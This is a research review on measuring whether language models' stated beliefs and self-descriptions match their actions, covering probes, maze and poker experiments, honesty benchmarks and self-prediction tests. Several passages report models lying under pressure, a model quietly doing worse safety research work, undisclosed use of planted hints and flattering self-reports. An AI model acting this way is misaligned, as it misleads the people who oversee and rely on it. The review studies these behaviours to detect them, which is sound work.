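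A system may also make predictable choices without being able to explain them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between options such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. An equation fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the attribute that the models named as most important had the largest effect in the equation only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the equation, since it only estimates what drove each choice.

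A single probability also does not determine how a belief will respond to new evidence. Someone who has seen 11 heads in 20 tosses and someone who has seen 1,100 in 2,000 might both put the chance of heads at 55%. After ten more heads, the observed share would be 70% for the first person but still about 55% for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) calls this difference the weight of a belief, and found that the weight can depend on whether a language model saw the outcomes or only read a statement about them. To predict later decisions, a tester therefore needs to measure both the belief's present value and how it changes.

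Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about events with two possible states, such as ill or well. A belief about three possible diagnoses would need at least two numbers, because the probabilities of two diagnoses determine the third. A software agent also makes many decisions in sequence and gathers evidence between them, so z could change at every step. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether an inferred belief would predict behaviour as well in such tasks.

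## Finding out why a report and an action disagree

With Smolin and Wilder's method, a tester can predict that a system will report a 70% chance of rain and refuse an even-odds bet that it will rain, but can't explain why. To find the cause, the tester needs evidence about what happens between the question and the answer. They can examine the network's internal activity or the system's written reasoning, or change either one and observe the effect.

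### Reading information from a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss-20b). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples with known answers, then test it on new ones.

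A successful probe shows that the activity contains some information, but the model may not use it. Suppose the prompt for the rain bet includes a weather forecast. A probe might read the forecast perfectly from the activity of a model that refuses every bet. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself, which is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by editing the activity and seeing whether the output changes, as it did for Othello-GPT.

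Ordinary probes need examples with known answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without them, called contrast-consistent search. They gave a model two versions of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and trained a probe to estimate the probability that each version was true. Training minimised this error:

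[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. On average, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe's accuracy didn't fall. The method seemed able to find correct answers inside a model even when the model's output was false.

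The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann disputed this. They tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. Their probes had very low error on the formula but were right only 50 to 57% of the time, where 50% was the lowest possible score. Some probes had learned to detect which sentences contained a negation. Other properties can also satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" always add to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

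The method is also unsuitable for measuring intermediate credences, such as 0.7. Probe outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 give an error of 0.09, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, whatever the model's credence.

Later results are more encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for an internal belief. In large models, the probes separated true statements from false ones well, and steering the model's internal activity along the directions they found reliably changed its behaviour. Probes trained on varied data also worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, so a tester still shouldn't treat a probe's output as an exact credence.

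### Dividing the cost of a bad choice

Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate how much of the setback from a bad move came from poor information and how much from failing to act on the information available. Their maze was a 9-by-9 grid with 39 open cells. At every step, gpt-oss-20b saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down.

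The researchers trained separate probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability, q(s), for each possible state s of the maze. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each state. This method searches for the values that make the model's moves most probable, assuming that the model tends to move to states it values more.

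Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let c be the action the model chose. The two costs are:

R = max over a of [Σ_s q(s) V(s, a)] − Σ_s q(s) V(s, c)

I = Σ_s q(s) [max over a of V(s, a)] − max over a of [Σ_s q(s) V(s, a)]

R is the belief-action gap, the expected value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given the estimated belief. I is the value of the missing information, which is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned the true state before choosing. Their sum is the expected regret, the average shortfall from the best action in each state.

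The refused $10 bet makes a simple example. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.7 in rain and wants as much money as possible:

| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | $10 | −$10 | $4 |
| Refuse the bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the weather first, then choose | $10 | $0 | $7 |

If the system refuses, R is $4 and I is $3. It loses $4 by not acting on its belief and another $3 because it can't know tomorrow's weather. If its credence were really 0.4, refusing would be the best choice and R would be zero. The expected regret would then be $4, all of it due to missing information.

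### Before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions. To measure them before the model reasoned, they made it choose a move immediately. The table also gives results for maze states that the researchers did not use to train the probes.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | New states, before reasoning | New states, after reasoning |
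|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of missing information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the estimated belief better, even though the estimate was less certain. In new states, the position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

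The rise in the value of missing information may reflect a worse probe, since it would be strange for the model to have less information about its position after studying the grid. The later probes read only the last three tokens before the action, and the model may no longer represent its position there once it has chosen a move. In a comparison on 15 states, the model always answered correctly when the researchers asked which neighbouring cells were blocked, while the probes were right 73 to 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

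The estimated values are a weaker part of the method. In new states, they predicted only 29.2% of moves before the model reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25% right. If the estimates miss one of the model's goals, a move that serves that goal looks like a failure to act on a belief. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not be in the same units. But the belief-action gap's share of the total regret doesn't depend on the units, and it fell from 69% to 46% (from 45% to 30% in new states). Different units can't explain the whole improvement, but a missed goal still might.

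In a separate experiment in a four-room maze, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the best moves instead of the agent's actual moves, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The network's activity therefore contained a much clearer pattern of good moves than the agent's behaviour did.

### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model stated a clear conclusion in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

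Changes in belief don't seem to explain most changes of move. The researchers asked the model six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door at many points during 46 decisions. It answered correctly 82.8% of the time before it settled on a move and 83.0% afterwards. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. However, the questions covered only the agent's immediate situation, so they would miss a changed belief about the best route to the goal.

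The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of at least 0.60 to the move that went with the reasoning, and at most 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt. Adding one sentence that called the model's second choice correct also changed its preference in most cases. The preference always changed when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

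Editing the internal activity had much less effect. A probe could use the activity for the last 12 tokens of reasoning to estimate fairly well how settled the choice was. But adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing all of the activity for those tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

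These failures don't prove that the model ignores the information. The researchers tried only some layers and some kinds of edit, and they knew of no edit that reliably steers this model, so they couldn't use one to check their method. Comparing the edits with text may also exaggerate the difference, because a sentence that names the correct move is more like an instruction than a new belief about the maze. Mendozza and Søgaard had more success steering representations of truth, so the results may depend on what kind of information the researchers edit.

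### Beliefs about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied games in which a player has to infer something hidden, whereas the maze prompt contained everything the agent needed to know. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each chose A or B in every round. The prompt gave the payoffs and the earlier moves but not the opponent's strategy, which might be to play A 70% of the time. The other games were a simplified form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players who share a secret word try to identify the one player who doesn't know it.

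The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They compared each model's stated beliefs with its "internal beliefs", meaning what a linear probe could read from the model's internal activity just before it chose. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activity.

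This result is weaker evidence of misreporting than it seems. The researchers trained the probes on up to 2,600 games with known answers, while the models stated their beliefs without any such training. A probe could learn to correct a consistent error in the model's estimate and so be more accurate than any belief the model had. The researchers did show that the probes weren't making all the inferences themselves. An equally simple predictor trained on the information in the prompt did almost as well at estimating the opponent's strategy, but was near chance at the two harder inferences they tested.

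The link from observations to beliefs weakened as the inferences became harder and the games went on longer. When the prompt described two types of opponent with different strategies, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type also changed its strategy between "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. Changes in the internal beliefs at first followed Bayes' rule more closely than changes in the stated beliefs did, but by the tenth round of the simplest game, the correlation between the internal changes and the correct ones had fallen by more than half.

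To test whether the model's actions followed from its beliefs, the researchers calculated the best response to each belief. Suppose playing A scores 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B scores 3 and 5. If the model believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time, the expected score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points for A and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 for B, so the model should play A.

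Playing the best response to its internal belief would have earned the model more than its actual play in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. The models would also have done better by acting on their stated beliefs, so this part of the result doesn't depend on the probes.

Some of these failures may have little to do with beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games, one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the other action in such a game has misused the payoffs, however accurate its belief about the opponent. The models also favoured the action labelled A, even when the researchers rearranged the labels. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B.

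Putting the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and substantially changed the models' choices, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. In the simplest game, steering the internal belief moved choices in the intended direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, steering did no better than chance.

Sobotka and colleagues give two possible reasons for the weak effect of steering. The model might have an accurate belief but translate it poorly into action, or it might choose using a more complex representation that the probe only partly captures. They count both as a belief-action gap, because the model leaves useful information unused either way. But in the second case, the probe hasn't measured the belief the model acts on, so comparing the probe's reading with the model's report wouldn't show whether the report is right.

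The main experiments required a single-letter answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning. The gap between stated beliefs and choices was smaller in newer models. GPT-5.4 mini's choices in the two-action games were close to the best response to its stated beliefs, but the gap reappeared in games with three actions.

### From reasoning to a conclusion to an action

A system that writes out its reasoning can go wrong at two steps. Its conclusion may not follow from its reasoning, or its action may not follow from its conclusion. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) looked for a knowing-doing gap in poker by having a language model judge whether a player's reasoning implied its final action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em.

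The measured rate of contradiction depended heavily on how Wang identified the model's conclusion. When a simple program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the action appeared to contradict the conclusion in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reasoning often mentioned several options, and the program picked out the wrong one. When Wang read the conclusion from a line labelled "DECISION" instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. But the model only had to repeat a word it had just written, so this agreement doesn't show that it would act on a belief it had reported in another conversation.

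To study the first step, Wang asked Haiku to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then contain. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying just enough to stay in. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, because 0.42 is more than 0.05 above 0.167, but it called and explained that its hand was only of "marginal strength".

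Wang classified 653 of Haiku's decisions that differed from the ones the rule would give with accurate estimates. In 37.8% of them, Haiku had badly misjudged its chance of winning. In 33.4%, its estimates were reasonable but it misapplied the rule. The rest were close calls. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, misapplying the rule accounted for only 8.4% of such decisions.

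In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required. Trouble comparing two numbers is an unlikely cause, because it would have produced errors in both directions. Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Haiku may have been cautious because it was trying to win instead of following the rule. The rule is a crude guide to poker, and a sensible player with a weak hand might not raise against several opponents. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically would reduce its caution whether that caution came from good judgment or a habit of hedging, so the experiment can't separate the two.

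### Statements made under pressure

All these methods assume that the system is trying to report its belief accurately. To find out whether it is lying, a tester can ask it the same thing with and without giving it a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* does this with about 1,500 examples. Each has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral prompts about the same fact.

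*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure. Some prompts, for instance, ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, while others test whether it will stand by a false statement it has already made. The researchers ask the model for its belief three times under neutral conditions, and add two indirect questions when the fact has only two possible values. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. Another language model extracts the relevant claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. A claim made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral belief.

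In the published results, which cover models up to early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Evasive answers and cases without a stable belief don't count as lies, so a model with a low share of lies may still not have been honest most of the time. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or lacked a stable belief in at least 27%.

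Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). A tester therefore can't assume that a knowledgeable system is sincere.

These rates depend on the prompts. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark, explains that people wrote the pressure prompts to get a particular set of models, mostly from 2024, to lie. Other models might respond differently to prompts designed for them. The automatic scoring also disagreed with human labels in about one in seven cases.

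A contradiction under pressure isn't always a lie. The prompt may change the model's belief, as telling Gemini that it was Qwen seems to have done. To try to prevent this, the benchmark leaves out prompts that claim there is new evidence. It also avoids obvious role-play and uses situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but it doesn't check the model's intention in each case. A model that writes a false press release may only be drafting what the user asked for.

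The quality of a model's work can also mislead people. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it in its output.

### Narrowing down the cause

For the rain bet, a tester can begin by repeating both prompts many times and having the system give its decision in a fixed format. The tester can then put the reported 70% into the prompt for the bet. If the system now accepts, it can act on that probability, so when it refused earlier it may have used a different probability or failed to retrieve this one. If it still refuses, the tester can offer the opposite bet, on dry weather. If the system refuses that too, it may be averse to risk or gambling. If it accepts, it may not believe the 70% figure.

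Asking about rain when the user has no apparent interest in the answer can help to detect insincerity. A probe can add evidence if the tester has access to the network, especially if editing what it reads also changes the bet. More than one cause may be present, and each leaves some room for doubt:

| Cause | Reports | Probes | Actions | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Vary when the tester repeats the question | May vary with the reasoning the system happens to write | Vary when the tester repeats the decision | Whether a stable belief lies behind the variation |
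| False belief | Wrong but consistent | Also indicate the false belief | Suit the false belief | Whether the probe missed correct information |
| Mistaken report | Wrong even when there is no reason to lie | More accurate than the report | Fit the probe better than the report | Whether the probe corrects errors the system really makes |
| Insincere report | Change when there is a reason to lie | Stay close to the neutral answer | Fit the neutral answer when the pressure is absent | Whether the pressure changed the belief or started a role-play |
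| Belief that changes between report and action | Differ when the tester asks again just before the action | Differ between the two contexts | Fit the later belief | Whether asking again changed the belief |
| Unexpected goal | Accurate and stable | Agree with the report | Lean consistently one way and respond to changes in the stakes | Whether the pattern is a goal or a fixed habit, such as caution |
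| Error in reasoning | State correct facts but draw the wrong conclusion | Contain the correct facts | Follow the wrong conclusion | Whether the written reasoning produced the action |
| Failure to use a belief | Accurate, even just before the action | Agree with the report, but editing the activity has little effect | Poor for the known goal, and may depend on irrelevant details such as an option's letter | Whether the probe found the representation that guides the action |

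## Asking a system how it behaves

If a system reports a 70% chance of rain but refuses an even bet on it, a tester may suspect that it avoids gambling. The tester can then ask, "Would you accept an even bet on something you thought was 70% likely?" This answer is also a report, but it describes the system's own conduct rather than the weather, and the tester can check it by offering such bets. Researchers have compared such answers with behaviour for habits such as flattering users, taking risks and refusing requests. Most have found that language models describe themselves poorly, though the results depend a good deal on how the researchers asked.

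### Designing the comparison

A question can be about a broad trait or a specific act. A questionnaire on the Big Five traits that many psychologists use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) might ask people whether they are generally cautious. One based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts what people do from their attitudes and intentions, might ask whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that even in people, correlations between broad traits and specific acts rarely exceed 0.20, while correlations between intentions and acts reach about 0.47.

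As in tests of beliefs about the world, a tester can ask a model how it behaves and then observe its behaviour in the same conversation or in a separate one. In the same conversation, the model can fit its behaviour to its answer. Using separate conversations is a harder test and usually a more realistic one, since few users start by asking a chatbot about its personality.

Human questionnaires may also miss how language models differ from one another. Researchers can instead write items about habits such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Finally, the behaviour has to be scored. A program can score multiple-choice answers, but choosing an action from a list is hardly the same as taking it. Free responses are closer to how a model behaves in use, but people or another language model must rate them.

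### Stated values and chosen actions

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in a pair might ask whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, while the other might ask the model to act as a summer camp counsellor and choose between an individual obstacle course and a team challenge. The models' answers to the two questions matched 49 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers.

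Rewording the questions changed few answers, so sensitivity to wording doesn't explain most of the mismatches. Weak views might explain the mismatches in models trained only to predict text. These models gave the two options similar probabilities, so a small difference between the questions could reverse the answer.

Some mismatches are weak evidence of whether a model's actions match its words. For example, a counsellor who values cooperation might still set up an obstacle course because the children enjoy it. Another 101 pairs tested economics, for instance by asking what GDP measures and then asking the model to calculate it, so a mismatch there is a failure to apply a definition. The models tested are also old, and the strongest is GPT-4 Turbo.

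In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models about 56 human values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In one task, each model rated its agreement with a value. In a separate task, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19% of the 7,392 cases.

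The paper's main score makes the gap look much larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18 and GPT-4o mini, the best model, 0.56. The score is:

F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

Here m is the number of mismatches, and b is the number of cases in which the model disagreed with a value and chose the opposing action. Because the models agreed with most values, b was small, and a modest number of mismatches lowered the score sharply. The percentage of matches, by contrast, can overstate consistency. Two unrelated sets of answers, each with 75% "agree", would still match in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. The models matched in 81 to 86% of cases, which is clearly better than that but far from perfect.

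Some of the pairings are again debatable. In one pairing counted as a mismatch, a model disagreed with valuing social power at work but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, all of which a manager can do without valuing power.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models' predictions about the trust game with how the models played it. In this game, the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to the second. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The models predicted how characteristics such as age or openness affect the amount people send, then played the first player in the role of 50 fictional people. The typical rank correlation between the predicted and actual orderings ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question.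 These figures are rough because a characteristic with only two values, such as US citizenship, can give a correlation of only 1 or −1.

When the models predicted dollar amounts, they greatly overestimated the effect of some characteristics. For openness, the predicted share of the variation was wrong by more than 50 percentage points. In a second experiment, each model predicted the moves it would make while playing one character over six rounds, and its errors generally grew as it predicted further ahead. The study tested how models play other people, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they describe themselves.

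### Questionnaires written for language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests whether models' self-reports were poor because the questionnaires were designed for humans. Contreras wrote 300 items about the habits of language models, and each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were stable and formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each model also responded five times to each of 20 ordinary requests, giving 2,500 responses. 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three language models rated all of them.

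On average, a model's description of itself correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, so there were real differences between models to describe. Noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect self-description to a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

People rated guardedness most reliably, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models, the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose wrote barely more words than the others.

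For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. A tester who used language models as judges might have concluded that self-reports of this trait were fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, so the comparison needs repeating.

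The format of the questions also mattered. Some questions asked models whether they agreed with a statement, and others described a situation and offered four responses. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, even when the questions concerned the same habits. So a model that gives the same answers each time a questionnaire is repeated may still not have one settled view of itself.

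Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They turned statements from human questionnaires into claims about the advice a model gives, then tested 25 models on 2,262 dilemmas based on those claims. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas where people were divided, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

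That isn't strictly a contradiction, because the middle of a rating scale needn't correspond to half of a particular set of dilemmas. Comparing models avoids this difficulty, but there too the self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues got much better results from questions about specific behaviour. They tested 11 models, using a card game to measure risk-taking, a sorting task to measure stereotyped associations, and other tests of resistance to social pressure and honesty about confidence. Each questionnaire asked about one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They varied the settings and system prompt to get about 54 observations per model and task, then calculated the correlation between reports and behaviour within each model.

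| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Response to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average for the first three behaviours was 0.40, similar to the figure for people. Big Five questions predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation.

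The researchers compare the negative result for stereotypes to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A fixed bias could also produce this result. If a model always endorses the fair policy, rejects the opposite one and shows the same bias each time, its behaviour will fit only the policy it rejects.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Contreras because the two studies measured different things. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether one model's behaviour changed along with its reports. Contreras tested whether a model that reported more caution than other models was in fact more cautious. Suppose model A rates its caution at 2 in one conversation and 3 in another, and refuses 40% and then 50% of doubtful requests. Model B rates its caution at 5 and then 6, but refuses only 10% and then 20%. Each model refuses more when its rating is higher,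 but model B refuses less than model A despite its higher ratings.

Contreras also asked about broad habits and used fresh conversations. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated the conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. For Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Both studies can therefore be right. A tester predicting how a deployed system will behave should give more weight to the results from separate conversations.

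A model's self-report may match its behaviour in the same conversation because some stable feature of the model produces both, or because answering the questionnaire changes the behaviour. The second explanation fits better for social pressure. The models' self-reports were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one case was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Honesty about confidence is a better candidate for a stable feature, since most of the correlation between self-report and behaviour remained when the two were in separate conversations.

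It is less clear which part of the questionnaire had the effect. The models tended to adopt whichever policy the questionnaire described, so its questions may have mattered more than the models' answers. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions in the context and replacing the answers with opposite ones.

When Mannekote and colleagues put a model's own predictions into the prompt for the trust game, the correlation between predictions and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8B version, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2 27B. When they altered the predictions slightly, none of the models followed them well (0.30, −0.14 and 0.08). A report in the prompt can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but models don't always follow it.

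Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving a model a character to play made its self-reports more stable between conversations, but did not clearly restore the correlation between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

### Reasons for a choice

A tester can also ask why a system made a particular choice. The equation that Freedman and Toni fitted to a model's earlier choices gives an answer to compare with the model's own. For two options A and B, it is:

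ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which A is better than B on attribute f, and β_f is the attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.2 and safety 1.6, so safety is the main reason for this choice, even though one level of efficacy counts for more than one level of safety. A model that names efficacy as the main reason because it usually matters most would be wrong about this choice.

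When a model named a different attribute from the equation's, the two largest contributions were often close in size. The model and the equation disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between those contributions, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap.

Freedman and Toni also tested whether the equation or the model's own answer better identified what affected the model's choice. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the attribute picked out by the equation changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named still changed it 36.0% of the time.

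Making a choice gave a model no obvious advantage in explaining it. When the researchers asked the same models in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the results matched the equation 61.3% of the time, about as often as the attributes the models had named when choosing. People can also be wrong about their reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. It also describes language models that used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

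### Self-knowledge or good guessing

Models sometimes describe themselves correctly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to have particular habits, such as writing insecure computer code, and found that the models could describe these habits, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly without having any special access to itself. It might have worked out the answer from its training examples, as an outsider could, or guessed it from what AI assistants usually do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) controlled for this by training one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour in new cases better than the second model predicts it, the first may be using information that only it has.

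The questions were about small details of short answers. For example, the model had to say what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, without writing the response. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%, so a difference in ability can't explain both results.

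Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model internally works out its likely answer and then picks out the detail it was asked about.

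If so, self-prediction should fail when the answer is too long to work out in this way, and it did. The models couldn't beat simple guessing on questions about a story or film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer in response to a hint or a user's doubt. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time.

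The control has a weakness, because similar models predict each other well and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses a study that found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. Lindsey thinks models do have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but agrees that these experiments don't show them examining their own processing.

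Later tests have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate reasoning text.

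Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a control that needs no training. They asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and asked them the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They compared the answers with measured behaviour across nine evaluations and 12 model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

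| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

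Seeing the questions improved predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The most capable models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but they weren't detectably better at identifying their own habits. On some evaluations, they may have failed only because they had few distinctive habits to identify, since nearly all models found the same subjects hard. But on tests of whether software agents follow a policy, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model.

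The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. In one evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B falsely said it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure on any subject.

Binder and colleagues' positive result is compatible with these failures. A model may be able to predict one word it would write without being able to predict how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. To answer the question about even bets, a system would need to predict its usual behaviour.

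### Detecting internal states

In other experiments, researchers ask models directly about their internal activity. Lindsey changed Claude's internal activity by adding a pattern that represented a concept, and Claude sometimes reported that something had been inserted. The prompt contained no sign of the change, so Claude must have used information from inside the network.

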